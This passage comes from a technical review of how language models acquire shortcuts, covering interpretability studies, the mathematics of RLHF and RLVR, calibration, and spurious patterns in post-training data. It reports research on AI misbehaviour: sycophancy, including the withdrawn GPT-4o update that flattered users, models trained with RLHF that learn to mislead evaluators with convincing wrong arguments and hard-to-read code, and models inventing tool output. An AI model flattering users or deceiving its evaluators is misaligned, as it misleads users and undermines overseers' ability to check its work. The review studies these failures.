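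The researchers then checked how well G could be predicted from the number of training passages that contained both tokens for a word. In transformers, the fit improved sharply early in training and then worsened, while G kept increasing. The models first relied on which tokens appeared together and later on something that these counts do not capture. This resembles the phases in which models first follow word frequency and short phrases. In the LSTM, an older type of network, the fit kept improving but G increased little.

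Wu and colleagues also found attention heads in the middle layers that carry information from the word in the note to the point just before the spoken word. Late in training, setting these heads to zero raised the average loss on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62. Removing the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. They found the same pattern, though somewhat weaker, when they replaced the notes with photographs.

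The departure from the counts is good evidence against the simplest statistical explanation, but the researchers tested only one kind of count, and other text statistics might fit better. The notes are also text, and Wu and colleagues accept that this version of the experiment can be seen as a study of how models connect symbols to one another. The photographs come closer to answering Bender and Koller's argument, in which the octopus had only the messages.

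### Several routes to one answer

In larger models, a sound method and a shortcut often operate together. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, can name Austin as the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Lindsey and colleagues found a path inside the model from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a correct answer alone would not show which route produced it.

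*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that this mixture is typical. In one experiment it describes, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest of the network, and found several sets with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that people should not expect a model's understanding to be in one place, or assume that success at one task implies success at a related one. On their view, a sound mechanism justifies trust only if the model reliably uses it and it controls the output.

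The month questions show why the last condition matters. Llama-3.1-8B often failed when the answer ran past December. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from these failures into an addition problem and got the correct sum in 63% of attempts, such as 30 for a question about twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. Something similar might explain how a model can encode the fact that a car must be at the car wash and still recommend walking, though testing only its answers cannot confirm this.

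These methods still explain only part of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their imitation network leaves some activity unexplained and does not show why attention heads select the information they do. Some of their edits also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Feucht and colleagues multiplied the size of the number signals by ten to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute.

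Disabling part of a network can also mislead researchers, because the output may stay the same even if the model normally uses that part. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on GPT-2 in which later attention heads took over when researchers disabled the ones that normally copied a name.

Most of the detailed results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Nikankin and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 does arithmetic in a similar way. These results also concern answers that a model gives without writing out steps. A model that writes out a long addition can write down the carried 1 and read it back for the next digit, so its text may follow the school method while its neurons add each pair of digits in some other way.

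## Models before and after fine-tuning on human feedback

Nearly all chatbots in public use have gone through post-training, so their failures may come from that stage as well as from pretraining. Many developers of open models also release the base version, which lets researchers compare a model before and after post-training.

### From comparisons to new probabilities

The reward model in RLHF learns from raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. It gives each response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers the first:

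P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 more than B, it is about 73%. The reward model learns by lowering the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons. This is the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, applied to raters' choices instead of tokens. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when A scores 1 more than B.

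Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. For each prompt, the training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The variable y runs over all possible responses, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for a response, and π(y) is the new model's. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

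To find the best solution, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, it becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term does not depend on the new model. The sum in the second term is the divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. Ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results.

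Suppose the starting model gives a fluent but shallow answer 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, and β is 0.5. A reward advantage of 1 then multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.4. If raters favour the sound answer by 1, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.74 while the shallow answer's stays at 0.9, so the sound answer's probability rises to 0.74/1.64, or about 45%. If they favour the shallow answer by 1, its weight rises from 0.9 to 6.65 while the sound answer's stays at 0.1, so the shallow answer's probability rises to about 99%.

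| Answer | Starting model | Raters favour the sound answer | Raters favour the shallow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow but fluent | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.985 |
| Sound | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.015 |

Because the starting model favoured the shallow answer, the same strength of preference nearly eliminates the sound answer in one case and leaves it in the minority in the other. A smaller β makes training follow the raters more closely. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 would raise the sound answer from 10% to over 99.9%, even though raters chose against it more than a quarter of the time.

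Whether an answer is true affects the formula only through the raters. If they don't check an answer, the reward model learns to predict how correct the answer looks to them.

A rater's quick judgement is often good enough. Raters can see at a glance whether a response follows the instructions, so RLHF is well suited to teaching a model to follow them. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF and related methods made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters probably recognise many of these without looking anything up, but a wrong birthday for an obscure person is much harder to spot.

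### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the reweighting formula, with β inverted, to work out when training increases it. Suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Training changes that probability by

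p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree with the user and m₀ is the average over responses that correct the user. If the starting model almost always corrects the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training changes little. The models most at risk are those that were unsure to begin with. The averages also depend heavily on the highest rewards, so a few very appealing flattering responses can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

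Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

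They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where the reward model scored agreement above correction, choosing from more responses made the answer more sycophantic. On the others it made the answer more truthful. Reward models therefore favour correction more often than not, and human feedback does not make every answer more sycophantic. But overall, a model version trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before that training.

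The bias comes from the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work which found that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, but they did not test this.

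#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT collect feedback of this kind. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

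The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward favours a frank reply by 1 and the thumbs favour a flattering one by 2. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs, the frank reply scores 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, and training makes flattery more common.

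OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline evaluations missed the sycophancy and that testers were not explicitly told to look for it. Some felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it responded well. That trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs ratings, because it also measured what users liked at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

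The case is good evidence that such a failure can reach a widely used product, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone caused it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together.

### Errors that persuade raters

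Flattery is easy to notice once someone looks for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback can also make a model's mistakes harder to detect. The study's 7-billion-parameter models are now small and old, but few other studies have measured the effect on people.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second, and paid them more for correct judgments.

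For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general chat preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward matched the evaluators' later judgments (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (0.63).

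After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
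|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the outputs after training, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

The models learned to argue better for wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. One of them passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the untrained model's program for the same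 problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Across tasks, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the model after its training, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less. This is the strongest evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

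The effect would probably be smaller if evaluators had an hour instead of three minutes, because they would catch more mistakes, but the study did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. However, developers who collect many quick comparisons work under similar pressure. The researchers also point out that checking a few examples by hand may not reveal the problem, because the checker can be misled too.

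### Confidence after post-training

Post-training can also break the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by the model's confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · | accuracy_k − confidence_k |

where n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. If a model is 85% confident on average in one group and right 65% of the time, that group contributes a gap of 0.2, weighted by its size. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

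OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in more recent open models. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and read the probability that each model gave to each option. These are four of their six comparisons:

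| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six models. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that accuracy sometimes fell as well. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence in its answers was about 96%.

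Pretraining corrects simple miscalibration because doing so lowers the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extends this argument to the meaning of whole answers. A model can learn to adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

They tested this by sampling many responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not. Base models also lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning first, as the theory predicts, because they could not determine in advance which answer the reasoning would lead to. Post-training is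 therefore not the only cause of poor calibration in models that reason before they answer.

Human feedback can make a model overconfident through the reweighting formula. For example, a calibrated base model might give its first choice a probability of 60% and be right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that choice 1 point higher than the alternatives whether or not it is right, and β is 0.5, the fine-tuned model's confidence rises to 92% with no gain in accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models favour confident responses regardless of correctness. But the companies that built these models combined several kinds of post-training, so a comparison with the base version does not show how much of the change came from human feedback.

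Part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

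#### Tests that reward guessing

A post-trained model could reply "I don't know" when it has not seen a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage it to guess. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is better even when p is 1/365, so a model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

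Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance might still score below a reasonable response with some invented details. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

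To stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being correct scores p − 9(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than 0.9, so a model does best by answering only when its confidence is above 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of others reward guessing.

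This argument about incentives fits the calibration results, but they did not test it by training models under the two scoring rules. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that developers mostly measure accuracy, so a loss of calibration can go unnoticed. The incentive argument also applies beyond human feedback, to any training that rewards only a correct final answer.

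### Accidental patterns in example responses

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach shortcuts. An early sign came from Llama 2, a 2023 model. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the base version's.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced many such problems to how developers assemble their training examples. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The prompts in a dataset may also share a style unrelated to its purpose. If that style is rare in the other datasets, the model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to the style.

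Most of their evidence comes from Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 from the research institute Ai2, which released all the training examples. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in those examples, 85% of them in one coding dataset. When a question about language uses formal words like this, the finished model sometimes answers with a program. To find the source of this behavior, the researchers searched for the training responses most similar to the unwanted one and counted which features their prompts shared. Of 1,000 matches, 831 had prompts with highly formal vocabulary.

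Another dataset, with about 11,000 examples, trains the model to challenge false assumptions. Around 250 examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to wrongly reject true assumptions in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. The model had learned to reject the form of the question, much as the models in the sentence-template experiments had linked facts to grammatical patterns.

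#### Effects on test scores

Two of these habits lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning problems. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of the responses in that dataset use sympy, a Python library. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it may invent the library's output.

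When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because the sympy results it invented were often wrong. The habit persisted through the later stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checked answers. This is somewhat surprising, since such training should penalise wrong results.

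The other habit came from examples in which the model had to extract information from a passage. These have headings such as "Context:" and often require a one-word answer. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this format, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average and often skipped its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, barely changed, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

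#### Experiments that establish the cause

To test whether the match between training examples and behaviour was a coincidence, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of the invention questions. The models rejected fewer true claims when the training data contained fewer examples that rejected false claims, or additional examples that accepted true ones. In every case they still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so rejecting false claims did not depend on the habit of rejecting true ones. Leaving out the rest of the dataset on false assumptions also made the models less likely to contradict true claims, which suggests that examples of different kinds reinforced each other.

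A second experiment examined a harmless pattern in Tülu 3, which often ends its answer to a mathematics problem in two numbered parts with the phrase "I hope it is correct". When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from all of the more than 100,000 training examples that contained it, the trained model never produced it. When they varied the mix of examples with and without the phrase, the model's use of it varied too. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same link between format and phrase with a different method.

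#### Commercial models

The researchers also looked for similar failures in commercial models. Their search program starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It writes hundreds of prompts with various features, has another language model score the responses, and builds the next prompts from the features that caused the worst responses. After up to 20 rounds, it keeps the most serious cases.

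Of the 75 final cases for each model, 52% were unjustified contradictions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily researchers can find failures by searching hard for them, not how often users encounter them. When the researchers rephrased the worst prompts and sampled many responses to each, the models typically still failed tens of percent of the time.

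When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It also wrongly answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The model can clearly do these sums, so the failure shows that its answers are brittle to changes in wording. The researchers could not confirm that Anthropic's training examples caused the failure, because those examples are not public.

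Tests through a programming interface may also exaggerate the failures that users of a chat product see. When Murray and colleagues included the long instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own apps, their search found fewer failures, and those it found were harder to reproduce. Even a few unrelated example conversations made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true facts.

The study mainly concerns supervised examples, so it provides little evidence about which shortcuts models learn from people's preferences. In Tülu 3, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict. The experiments that removed or added examples did not include those later stages. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the habits the researchers tested, so larger size did not solve the problem.

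### Training methods on deliberately biased data

If supervised fine-tuning picks up accidental patterns, training on preferences might be safer, because it shows the model a bad response alongside a good one. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO) and a related method called KTO. They started from Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that had already been through post-training, and put a misleading pattern into either 10% or 90% of the new training data. These are the average accuracies for four of their nine patterns:

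| Task and pattern | Supervised, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Documents: the preferred response is always "no answer" | 0.47 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.31 → 0.20 |

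Misleading patterns that required certain words or a date hardly changed accuracy, even when they were in 90% of the data. The large drop came when the training taught models to reply that a document contained no answer. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning then lost about three quarters of their accuracy, while those trained with DPO lost under a tenth. Supervised training still gave the best results on most of the document questions, and the preference methods did better on mathematics.

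These results do not show that preference training is inherently more resistant to shortcuts. The supervised models trained on their data three times, at a learning rate about four to seven times as high as that of the other models, which trained on theirs once. The supervised models therefore probably moved further from the starting model, towards whatever patterns the data contained. The high mathematics scores after DPO and KTO may reflect what the models could already do before the experiment. Shuieh and colleagues also wrote the preferred responses themselves, so the study does not test whether human raters would have rewarded the patterns.

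### Does post-training only expose what pretraining taught?

Some researchers hold that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and that post-training only selects which of its abilities and styles an assistant shows. The small amount of post-training data makes this plausible, and the changes in accuracy are consistent with it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of six models the same prompt, the post-trained versions scored an average of 3.7 points higher on MMLU, a small gain compared with the base models' scores.

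Post-training also teaches new behaviour, including new shortcuts, even where it adds little knowledge of the world. Tülu 3 did not use its phrase about hoping to be correct unless the supervised examples contained it. Llama 3.1 must already have been able to write those words, but post-training linked them to two-part mathematics problems. Tülu 3 also learned its own identity from 220 of about 940,000 examples, and then sometimes told users that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The false rejections of true inventions likewise reflect a new rule about when to use an old ability.

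The reweighting formula supports part of the claim, because it multiplies starting probabilities and so can never produce a response to which the starting model gave zero probability. But language models give almost every response some probability. With β at 0.5, a reward advantage of about 7 would be enough to take a response from one in a million to an even chance. In practice, however, the model would have to write such a response during training before anyone could reward it. Supervised training does not have this limit, because its examples contain the response.

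## Models trained on checked results of their answers and actions

Reinforcement learning on checked results bases the reward on a check of the model's answer or actions instead of a rater's opinion. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For code, a program runs unit tests, which give the code an input and compare its output with the correct one. For a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In a game or other environment, the reward depends on the result of the model's actions, such as whether it wins.

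### One training step

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. The model writes eight solutions, sampling each token from its current probabilities. Two give the answer 1 and six give other answers. The checker tests only the final answer, and gives a reward r of 1 to the two solutions with the correct answer and 0 to the rest.

A common method called GRPO, whose formula Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, then compares each solution with the others in its group:

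A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A is +1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. To do this, it increases the average, over all tokens, of

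min( w·A, clip(w)·A )

Here w is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip(w) keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.5, raising that probability above 0.6 brings no further gain in this step. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in RLHF. The model then writes new solutions to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

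A correct solution counts for more when fewer of the others in its group are correct. Its A is 2.65 if it is the only correct solution of eight, and 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in a solution also gets the same A, so the method rewards a mistaken step if the final number is right. In this example, a model that guessed among the five possible remainders would be right 1.6 times in eight on average. Two successes are therefore no evidence that the model can do the problem, but the update still reinforces both solutions.

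### Performance under changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared this training with supervised fine-tuning. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

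The researchers first gave a Llama model with 11 billion parameters some supervised training. From that common starting point, they continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. The table shows the results under the changed rules, as the share of card problems solved and the share of correct navigation steps:

| Task | Starting point | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
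|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The supervised models lost much more accuracy than the reinforcement learning models gained, which was only about three points in the card game. Those gains also depended on letting the model try again after feedback from the checker. Accuracy under the new card rule rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

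Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and then looked for its cause. They instructed a supervised model to answer Sokoban puzzles with numbers for the four directions, but scored its answers by the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It did almost as well as in training, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction, which had been the same in every training example. When the researchers varied the names of the moves during training, the model followed new names too.

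This is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term, and better training data removed it. For harder puzzles, the model also needed examples with written reasoning. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning in these two games. However, the written reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained on the same games by reinforcement learning, so the supervised model benefited indirectly from that training.

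In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, its scores in other subjects had hardly improved, and some had fallen. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Even training on long solutions to a simple number game helped with science and code, apparently because the solutions showed how to check a step and go back. Weaker models trained on the same data tended to copy the length of the solutions without becoming much more accurate.

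Hou and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons gave supervised training less data than reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while the supervised model was trained on one correct solution. When they trained the supervised model on as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000 in all, it did about as well as the reinforcement learning model on reasoning tests outside mathematics. The larger set contained more of the unusual solution methods, which may explain the gain. The best mixture of training solutions took 90% from a model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

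The claim in Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too strong. Supervised training can generalize if its examples are varied and show the reasoning. Reinforcement learning has the practical advantage of producing suitable examples from the model's own attempts.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves more problems after this training may have gained an ability, or it may use an old one more consistently. To separate the two, researchers let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

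pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A large k shows what a model can do at all, and k = 1 shows how reliable it is. An invented example with two problems shows how the measures can move in opposite directions:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

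Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could solve.

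Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the problems. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

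*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small replication with a 14-billion-parameter model, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a set of 30 problems, that drop in pass@64 would mean one fewer problem solved.

#### Why pass@k falls

The reweighting formula for RLHF does not predict this loss. If every correct response earns the same reward, ideal training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. This raises both the success rate and pass@k on every problem the model could sometimes solve. The loss must therefore come from differences between actual and ideal training.

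Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the model samples its usual solutions most often, so training reinforces those and makes rarer ones less likely. Most of this training cannot improve pass@256, because the model would already almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. If about one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. More practice on such a problem can raise pass@1, but it also narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can make the model fail on other problems.

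In one training run on about 7,500 mathematics problems, most of the benefit came early. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found gains that did not show in the total. Some problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Part of this may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. A more convincing test trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so training could only make those wrong attempts less probable. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

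Chen and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The only large gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, was three problems out of 30. So a fall in pass@k does not prove that a model has learned nothing new, but the model gained few new abilities in this experiment.

#### Combining old skills

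Controlled experiments show more clearly what the model gains. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic with made-up symbols, so that a small model could not rely on what it had learned before. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught some models to work forwards, some to work backwards, and some to choose between the two at random. They then trained the models on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

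The models that could use only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy. Those that could use both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem. They also made fewer mistakes when using each method. No model developed a method that was not in the earlier examples.

Improving old skills can produce results that look new. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 4.5 million attempts. If further training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed 21% of the time. Before that training, the model could do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have revealed the solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that better performance on small subtasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that its base model lacked.

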